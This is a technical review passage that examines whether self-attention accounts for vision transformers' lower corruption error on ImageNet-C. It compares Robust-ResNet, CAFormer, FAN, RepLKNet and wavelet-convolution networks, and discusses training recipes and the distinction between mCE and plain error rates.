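A convolution in the feed-forward layer can supply position information as well as mix neighbouring tokens. *TransNeXt* (2023) started from a modified PVTv2-B1 with an mCE of 55.0. Replacing the convolutional feed-forward layer with a gated one that had no convolution raised mCE to 59.5, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Adding a 3×3 depthwise convolution to the gate lowered mCE to 54.6.

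But the convolution was this network's only deliberate source of position information at that point. Removing position information from DeiT-Ti raised its mCE from 71.1 to 82.4, so losing it could explain the entire 4.5-point increase in the TransNeXt experiment.

The results for DeiT are easier to interpret because DeiT already has position information. Mao and colleagues also tried other ways of supplying it to DeiT-Ti, and none lowered mCE. Computing position information from the tokens themselves, usually with a depthwise convolution, gave an mCE of 72.5. Better position information therefore probably doesn't explain the 6.1-point gain from the convolutional feed-forward layer.

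Extra depth is also an unlikely explanation. *Incorporating Convolution Designs into Visual Transformers* tested a 1×1 convolution in the same place, which adds a layer without mixing neighbouring tokens, and DeiT-Ti's clean accuracy fell by 1.9 points. The mixing therefore seems to matter, at least on clean images. Mao and colleagues suggest it helps because each token gets information from its neighbours while attention can still connect distant parts of the image.

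Larger transformers may benefit less from built-in convolution. Mao and colleagues combined the convolutional stem and feed-forward layer with several other changes, including a different stage layout, to make the basic RVT. Its mCE is 12.9 points below DeiT's at the Ti size, 4.5 at S and 1.2 at B. The Ti comparison favors RVT because it has 8.6 million parameters against DeiT's 5.7 million, but the S and B pairs are almost equal in size. Perhaps a large transformer learns enough local mixing through attention alone. The gates in ConViT are evidence against this, because the larger versions use position in more layers.

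### Mixed blocks and separate stages

*TransNeXt* also lists mCEs for MaxViT, in which every block contains both convolution and attention. CAFormer keeps the two in separate stages and includes networks with similar clean accuracy.

| MaxViT | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | mCE | CAFormer | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 30.9 | 83.4% | 49.6 | S18 | 26 | 83.6% | 47.4 |
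| Small | 68.9 | 84.4% | 46.4 | S36 | 39 | 84.5% | 44.7 |
| Base | 119.5 | 84.9% | 43.6 | M36 | 56 | 85.2% | 42.6 |

CAFormer has the lower mCE in each pair, by 1.0 to 2.2 points, and fewer parameters. This is weak evidence against putting both operators in every block. But the figures come from different papers, the training recipes differ, and published scores for the same network have differed by this much. There seem to be no controlled comparisons from 2025 or 2026 that move the same convolutions between mixed blocks and separate stages and measure corruption error.

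## Is attention itself responsible for the gain?

Attention probably accounts for part of the gain. Changes to the training recipe, channel processing, stem and convolution blocks all lower corruption error too, and with enough of them, purely convolutional networks match DeiT-S, an early vision transformer, on ImageNet-C. Attention's contribution is easier to isolate in networks that are alike in most other respects, such as ConvFormer and CAFormer, and the gain there is smaller.

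### The training recipe

A transformer can look more robust than a convolutional network just because it was trained with a better recipe. To check this, Zhou and colleagues trained both ResNet-50 and ViT-S with the DeiT recipe, which includes strong augmentation such as CutMix and RandAugment. They then changed each network one step at a time.

| Network | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original recipe | 76.0% | 76.7 |
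| with the DeiT recipe | 79.0% | 69.7 |
| and squeeze-and-excitation | 79.8% | 63.1 |
| and strided convolution | 80.2% | 61.6 |
| ViT-S with 8 blocks, original recipe | 77.9% | 63.5 |
| with the DeiT recipe | 79.3% | 57.1 |
| and 12 narrower blocks | 79.9% | 56.2 |

The DeiT recipe lowers mCE by 7.0 points for ResNet-50 and 6.4 points for ViT-S. ViT-S leads by 12.6 points when both networks use the recipe, almost the same as the 13.2 points between the original versions, so the recipe doesn't explain why this ViT-S is more robust than this ResNet-50. If only ViT-S used the recipe, the comparison would be unfair, because its lead would grow to 19.6 points and about a third of that would come from training.

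The same recipe can also give different results in different studies. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with the DeiT recipe for 300 epochs and measured an error of 51.2% on corrupted images. That corresponds to an mCE of about 65, more than four points below the value from Zhou and colleagues.

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, object to training both kinds of network with the same recipe, because it can weaken one of them. They criticise Bai and colleagues for cutting DeiT's training from 300 epochs to 100 and removing some augmentation and regularisation. The shorter training seems to matter, since DeiT-S has a corruption error of 48.0% in Bai and colleagues' study and 42.8% in the 300-epoch results of Wang and colleagues. But ResNet-50's error is also lower in the longer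 training runs, so the gap between the two networks changes only from 7.6 to 8.4 percentage points.

Extra training data can cause a larger mismatch between the models being compared. Pinto and colleagues point out that Morrison and colleagues compared transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21K with convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1K.

### Channel attention

Squeeze-and-excitation (SE), which lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 69.7 to 63.1, is a form of channel attention. It averages each channel over all positions and uses a small network to turn the averages into one weight per channel:

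$$s = \sigma\big(W_2 \, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 \bar{x})\big), \qquad y_i = s \odot x_i$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of all tokens, and σ keeps each weight between 0 and 1. Every position gets the same weights, so SE can't copy information from one particular position to another. But like self-attention, SE adapts to the image and uses information from all positions. SE might help by turning down channels that respond strongly to a corruption, but the experiment doesn't test this.

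SE improves ResNet-50's clean accuracy by only 0.8 points, yet it lowers mCE almost as much as the new training recipe does. After the change to strided convolution, ResNet-50 is just 5.4 points behind the 12-block ViT-S.

But that comparison favours ResNet-50, because ViT-S has no channel attention. Zhou and colleagues also tested three kinds of channel attention in their FAN version of ViT-S. All the networks in the next table use ordinary self-attention to mix positions.

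| Channel attention | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| None (12-block ViT-S) | 79.9% | 56.2 |
| Channel self-attention | 81.3% | 51.4 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 81.2% | 50.0 |
| Efficient channel attention | 82.5% | 47.7 |

With SE in both networks, the transformer has an mCE of 50.0 and the improved ResNet-50 has 61.6. The gap is back to 11.6 points, so channel attention doesn't explain the transformer's advantage over ResNet-50.

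Attention seems to explain much of FAN's advantage over a plain ViT. Channel self-attention compares every channel with every other, which makes 147,456 pairs for FAN-S's 384 channels. The efficient version of channel attention compares each channel's pattern across the image with a single pattern averaged over all channels. It also replaces the softmax with a sigmoid, so one channel can have a large weight without reducing the weights of the others. This version uses about half as much memory as channel self-attention, and its mCE is 3.7 points lower.

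Channel attention may not account for the whole 8.5-point drop in mCE from 56.2 to 47.7. FAN-S has 28 million parameters and the plain ViT-S has 22 million, and DeiT's scaling trend suggests that an increase of this size lowers mCE by roughly one to three points. Zhou and colleagues also say they added a depthwise convolution to the feed-forward layer when comparing FAN with other leading networks, and that comparison also includes the 47.7 score. Tian and colleagues found that a convolution there lowered DeiT-S's mCE by 2.2 points. If the FAN network that scored 47.7 has this convolution, channel attention may account for only about three to five of the 8.5 points.

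Channel attention also helps a transformer with windowed attention. It lowers Swin-T's mCE from 59.6 to 54.5.

### Robust-ResNet

Wang and colleagues asked which parts of a transformer besides attention could make a convolutional network robust. They started with four versions of ResNet, each with a different block built around a depthwise convolution. All four need about as much computation as DeiT-S and use its training recipe. Their clean accuracy is between 79.6% and 80.0%, close to DeiT-S's 79.8%, but they make more errors than DeiT-S on corrupted images.

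The researchers made three changes, none of which adds attention:

- **Patch stem:** a stem with 16×16-pixel patches, like ViT's, replaces the usual ResNet stem.
- **Larger kernels:** the depthwise convolutions grow from 3×3 to 11×11, or to 7×7 in the inverted block, where larger kernels made training unstable.
- **Fewer layers:** each block keeps one activation layer and one normalisation layer instead of three of each.

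The table gives plain error rates on ImageNet-C, in percent. An inverted block expands the number of channels inside the block, and the last two block types move its depthwise convolution to the beginning or the end.

| Changes | Bottleneck | Inverted | Inverted, convolution first | Inverted, convolution last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 | 49.0 | 48.7 |
| Patch stem | 44.3 | 42.5 | 43.9 | 43.8 | 43.6 |
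| Fewer layers | 49.3 | 47.0 | 45.0 | 46.4 | 46.9 |
| Larger kernels and fewer layers | 45.2 | 46.7 | 42.9 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Patch stem and larger kernels | 42.5 | 41.1 | 43.7 | 43.7 | 42.8 |
| Patch stem and fewer layers | 43.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 40.7 | 41.7 |
| All three | 42.3 | 42.1 | 40.9 | 41.6 | 41.7 |

All four finished networks, called Robust-ResNets, do slightly better than DeiT-S, which has an error of 42.8%. Wang and colleagues trained each network three times, which is rare in this field, and the average errors were between 41.2% and 41.9%, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6 points. The advantage is therefore fairly consistent, but it is small. The researchers also apparently chose the final designs by comparing many on the same benchmarks, a form of tuning that DeiT-S did not have.

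The patch stem has the largest effect. It lowers corruption error by 5.1 points on average, although clean accuracy falls by 1.2 to 2.1 points. The average error falls as patch size increases, from 49.4% with 4×4 patches to 46.4% with 8×8 and 43.6% with 16×16.

Larger patches also give the network a coarser grid. With 16×16 patches, the first three stages work on 14×14 tokens, the same grid as in DeiT. Mao and colleagues found that moving attention to finer grids raised mCE, so part of a plain transformer's robustness might come from its coarse grid. But a stem of four 3×3 convolutions, which reduces the image by the same factor, gave an average error of 48.0%, barely better than the original networks. So a coarse grid isn't enough, and how the stem forms the tokens also matters. Perhaps a single linear step over 256 pixels averages out more noise than several small convolutions do, but the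 experiment doesn't show why.

Using fewer activation layers lowers error by 1.8 points on average, but the position of the remaining activation matters a lot. It works best after the layer that expands the channels. In the block that ends with the convolution, keeping only the final activation cut clean accuracy from 79.6% to 68.8% and raised corruption error to 65.1%.

The benefit of larger kernels depends on the other changes. They lower the average error by 2.3 points in networks with fewer layers and by 0.9 points in networks with a patch stem. When a network has both, larger kernels make no difference on average. This may be because the patch stem already puts the tokens on a coarse grid, where even a small kernel covers much of the image.

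Tests with distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs, also suggest that architecture matters. Bai and colleagues found that ResNet-50 didn't become as robust as DeiT-S by learning from it, and concluded that DeiT's robustness came from its architecture. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test with their own networks, using DeiT-S as the teacher, the unmodified networks still had errors of 47.9% to 50.8%, while the Robust-ResNets had errors of 41.0% to 42.4%. This supports the conclusion about architecture, but shows that attention needn't be the part responsible.

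On ImageNet-A at 224 pixels, Robust-ResNets classify 11.8% to 14.0% of the images correctly, much less than the 19.9% for DeiT-S. At 320 pixels, Robust-ResNets classify 19.0% to 22.3% correctly, compared with 23.6% for DeiT-S.

### Is Robust-ResNet's 34.9 an mCE?

The 34.9 that *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* lists as the mCE of a large Robust-ResNet is a plain error rate. It can't be compared with the mCE of 42.6 for CAFormer-B36, the largest CAFormer, even though both models use the same training data and resolution. The Robust-ResNet's apparent 7.7-point lead is therefore not evidence that attention is unnecessary.

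The listed network matches one from Wang and colleagues in its computation, clean accuracy and scores on two other test sets. They report plain error on ImageNet-C and give 41.6 for ConvNeXt-T. Finder, Amoyal and colleagues (2024), in *Wavelet Convolutions for Large Receptive Fields*, report both measures for ConvNeXt-T, an error of 41.6% and an mCE of 53.2. The ratio between them gives an estimate of Robust-ResNet's mCE:

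$$34.9 \times \frac{53.2}{41.6} \approx 44.6$$

The same calculation with DeiT-B, whose error is 37.9% and whose mCE is 48.5, gives 44.7.

| Network | Multiply-adds (billions) | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAFormer-M36 | 13.2 | 85.2% | 42.6 |
| Large Robust-ResNet | 17.3 | 81.6% | about 44.6 |
| ConvFormer-M36 | 12.8 | 84.5% | 46.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 15.4 | 83.8% | 46.8 |

After the correction, Robust-ResNet is about two points behind CAFormer-M36 and still ahead of the other two convolutional networks. Its clean accuracy is low, but it retains about 79.8% of that accuracy on corrupted images, compared with about 78.3% for CAFormer-M36. CAFormer-M36 is still the better choice of classifier because it is more accurate on both clean and corrupted images and needs less computation.

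### Very large kernels

If attention makes networks robust because it reaches the whole image, convolutions with much larger kernels should help too. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares RepLKNet, a convolutional network with kernels of up to 31×31, with ViT and with BiT, a family of large ResNets. All the models were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K in similar but not identical ways.

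They report an mCE of 36.5 for RepLKNet-31B and 45.5 for the much larger ViT-L. Another result in the same study makes the 36.5 doubtful, so the gap is weak evidence for convolution. At the highest severity, averaged over 19 corruptions, RepLKNet-31B classifies 49.2% of images correctly, ViT-L 49.9%, and ConvNeXt-B 53.2%. *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* reports an mCE of 41.9 for ConvNeXt-B with ImageNet-21K pre-training. If all these figures are right, RepLKNet-31B is the worst of the three on severe corruption and by far the best overall.

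The 36.5 is probably a plain error rate, like Robust-ResNet's 34.9. The same conversion gives an mCE of about 46.7. ConvNeXt-B would then be the most robust, followed by ViT-L and RepLKNet-31B, the same order as at the highest severity. On this reading, a convolutional network with large kernels roughly matches a transformer with the same clean accuracy of 85.2%, rather than beating it by nine points.

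In the more useful experiment, Chen and colleagues changed only the kernels, replacing every large kernel in RepLKNet-31B with a 3×3 kernel and retraining the network with the same augmentation and schedule. Accuracy at the highest severity fell from 49.2% to 39.1%, below ViT-B's 42.2%, and accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 29.4% to 14.6%. The comparison leaves out the small-kernel network's clean accuracy, so it doesn't show how much of the loss is specific to corrupted images.

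RepLKNet also lacks the vulnerability to high-frequency noise that Park and Kim found in ResNet. When Chen and colleagues repeated that test, RepLKNet lost no more than about 6 points of accuracy over most of the frequency range. For one high-frequency band, the loss was 5.0 points with large kernels and 10.6 with 3×3 kernels, compared with 6.6 for ViT-B. Convolutional networks are therefore not all vulnerable to high-frequency noise, and their vulnerability depends heavily on kernel size.

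Kernels don't need to be very large to help. When Chen and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T with kernels from 3×3 to 51×51, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 5.2% at 3×3 to 9.9% at 13×13, but only to 10.7% at 51×51. They didn't report ImageNet-C results for this series. ConvNeXt-B, which uses 7×7 kernels, also beat RepLKNet-31B, though the two designs differ in other ways.

### Wavelet convolutions

A wavelet convolution can cover the whole image without a large kernel. Finder and colleagues split each channel into a half-resolution version and three maps of fine detail. They apply a small convolution to each part, then repeat both steps on the half-resolution version. The inverse transform combines the results. A 5×5 kernel at the fifth level covers 160×160 positions, more than the 56×56 grid of a network's first stage.

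They put this operation in place of ConvNeXt's 7×7 convolutions in all four stages.

| Network | Clean accuracy | mCE | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1% | 53.2 | 21.7% |
| with wavelet convolutions | 82.5% | 52.0 | 29.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8% | 46.8 | 24.5% |
| with wavelet convolutions | 84.1% | 45.6 | 35.3% |

Giving every stage global reach lowers mCE by 1.2 points in both networks. In CAFormer, late attention lowers mCE by an average of 3.6 points relative to a network with 7×7 convolutions. The two experiments use different base networks, but they suggest that reach alone doesn't explain the benefit of attention.

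Higher clean accuracy could explain the whole effect of wavelet convolutions. From ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-B, mCE drops by about 3.8 points for each extra point of clean accuracy. At that rate, gains of 0.4 and 0.3 points in clean accuracy would lower mCE by about 1.5 and 1.1 points. In the CAFormer comparison, however, roughly half of the mCE reduction remained after the same kind of adjustment.

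The results also cast some doubt on the idea that transformers handle blur well because they rely on coarse shapes. Wavelet convolutions considerably raised ConvNeXt-T's shape bias, which is the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when its shape and texture conflict. But error rose from 50.4% to 50.9% under defocus blur and fell only from 43.6% to 43.4% under motion blur. In ConvNeXt-B, wavelet convolutions reduced error for all three kinds of noise but increased it from 28.1% to 31.8% under changed contrast.

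### Does attention prevent a network from using shortcuts?

Attention might also improve robustness by helping a network use more of the evidence in an image. Pinto and colleagues tested this idea by joining one of two handwritten digits to a photograph of a car or a truck. In training, one digit always came with cars and the other with trucks, so a network could learn from either half. At test time, they randomised one half to see which half the network had used.

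Nearly all the networks, with or without attention, had learned to use only the digit. Their accuracy fell to about 48%, no better than guessing, when the digits were random, but stayed above 99% when the photographs were random. ViT-L was a slight exception, with 52.8% accuracy on random digits and 95.7% on random photographs. Attention gives a network access to the whole image but doesn't ensure that it uses all the information there.

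The same study compared ConvNeXt with ViT and Swin on four sets of unusual images and found no overall winner. On ImageNet-A, for example, ConvNeXt-B classified 52.6% of images correctly, ahead of Swin-B at 49.7% and ViT-L at 47.1%. But between the larger versions of Swin and ConvNeXt, Swin-L was ahead, with 59.5% to ConvNeXt-L's 58.2%. The main results don't include ImageNet-C, so they are only indirect evidence about corruption.

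Pinto and colleagues used each network's own training recipe so that each could perform at its best. This is the right comparison for choosing a network, but it is less helpful for isolating the effect of attention, because ConvNeXt and Swin differ in more than their token mixers.

### The cases for and against attention

The best evidence that attention is responsible is that CAFormer has a lower mCE than ConvFormer at every size, and the two designs differ in little besides their late token mixers. Wavelet convolutions widen the receptive field without using image-dependent weights, and their smaller effect suggests that such weights matter. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) also supports this, as it lowered the relative mCE of two transformers by changing how they compute their attention weights.

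One could object that CAFormer used a different optimiser from ConvFormer, and that ConvFormer is not the most robust convolutional network anyone could build. ConvFormer's stem reduces the image by a factor of only four. A 16×16 patch stem lowered the error of the ResNets by 5.1 points, equivalent to about 6.5 points of mCE, and an equal gain would take ConvFormer past CAFormer. But the same stem might also help CAFormer, and it might help both networks less than it helped the ResNets.

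The best evidence against attention being responsible for the gain is that Robust-ResNet matches DeiT-S's robustness without it. Attention therefore isn't necessary for that level of robustness, and the result suggests that studies comparing DeiT with ResNet-50 credited attention for gains that came from other parts of the transformer. Those parts can also produce high accuracy on clean images. In *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision*, a large network whose blocks don't mix positions reached 80.4%, with only the stem and the downsampling layers combining information from different places. ImageNet-C results for this network would be a useful baseline, but the paper doesn't report any.

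Defenders of attention can answer that DeiT-S is easy to match. Newer networks with attention do better, as the next table shows for networks of similar size. The estimates for Robust-ResNet use the conversion from plain error.

| Network | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| CAFormer-S18 | 83.6% | 47.4 |
| FAN-S-ViT | 82.5% | 47.7 |
| Robust-ResNet, best version with extra training branches | 80.7% | about 48.7 |
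| ConvFormer-S18 | 83.0% | 51.7 |
| Robust-ResNet, best version without them | 79.2% | about 52.3 |
| DeiT-S | 79.9% | 54.6 |

The extra branches are small convolutions that run beside the large ones during training and merge into them afterwards. They lowered the plain error of one Robust-ResNet from 41.6% to 38.1%, but changed the error of the other three by only −1.2 to +0.5 points, so the 48.7 may be partly due to luck. Even so, it is close to the results of the networks with attention. Those networks don't rely on attention alone, since CAFormer has convolution in its early stages and FAN has channel attention.

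A more decisive test would replace the 11×11 convolutions in a Robust-ResNet with self-attention and keep everything else the same. On a 14×14 grid, an 11×11 kernel covers up to 121 of the 196 positions, so the two networks would have similar reach. The comparison would therefore mainly test whether computing the weights from the image helps.
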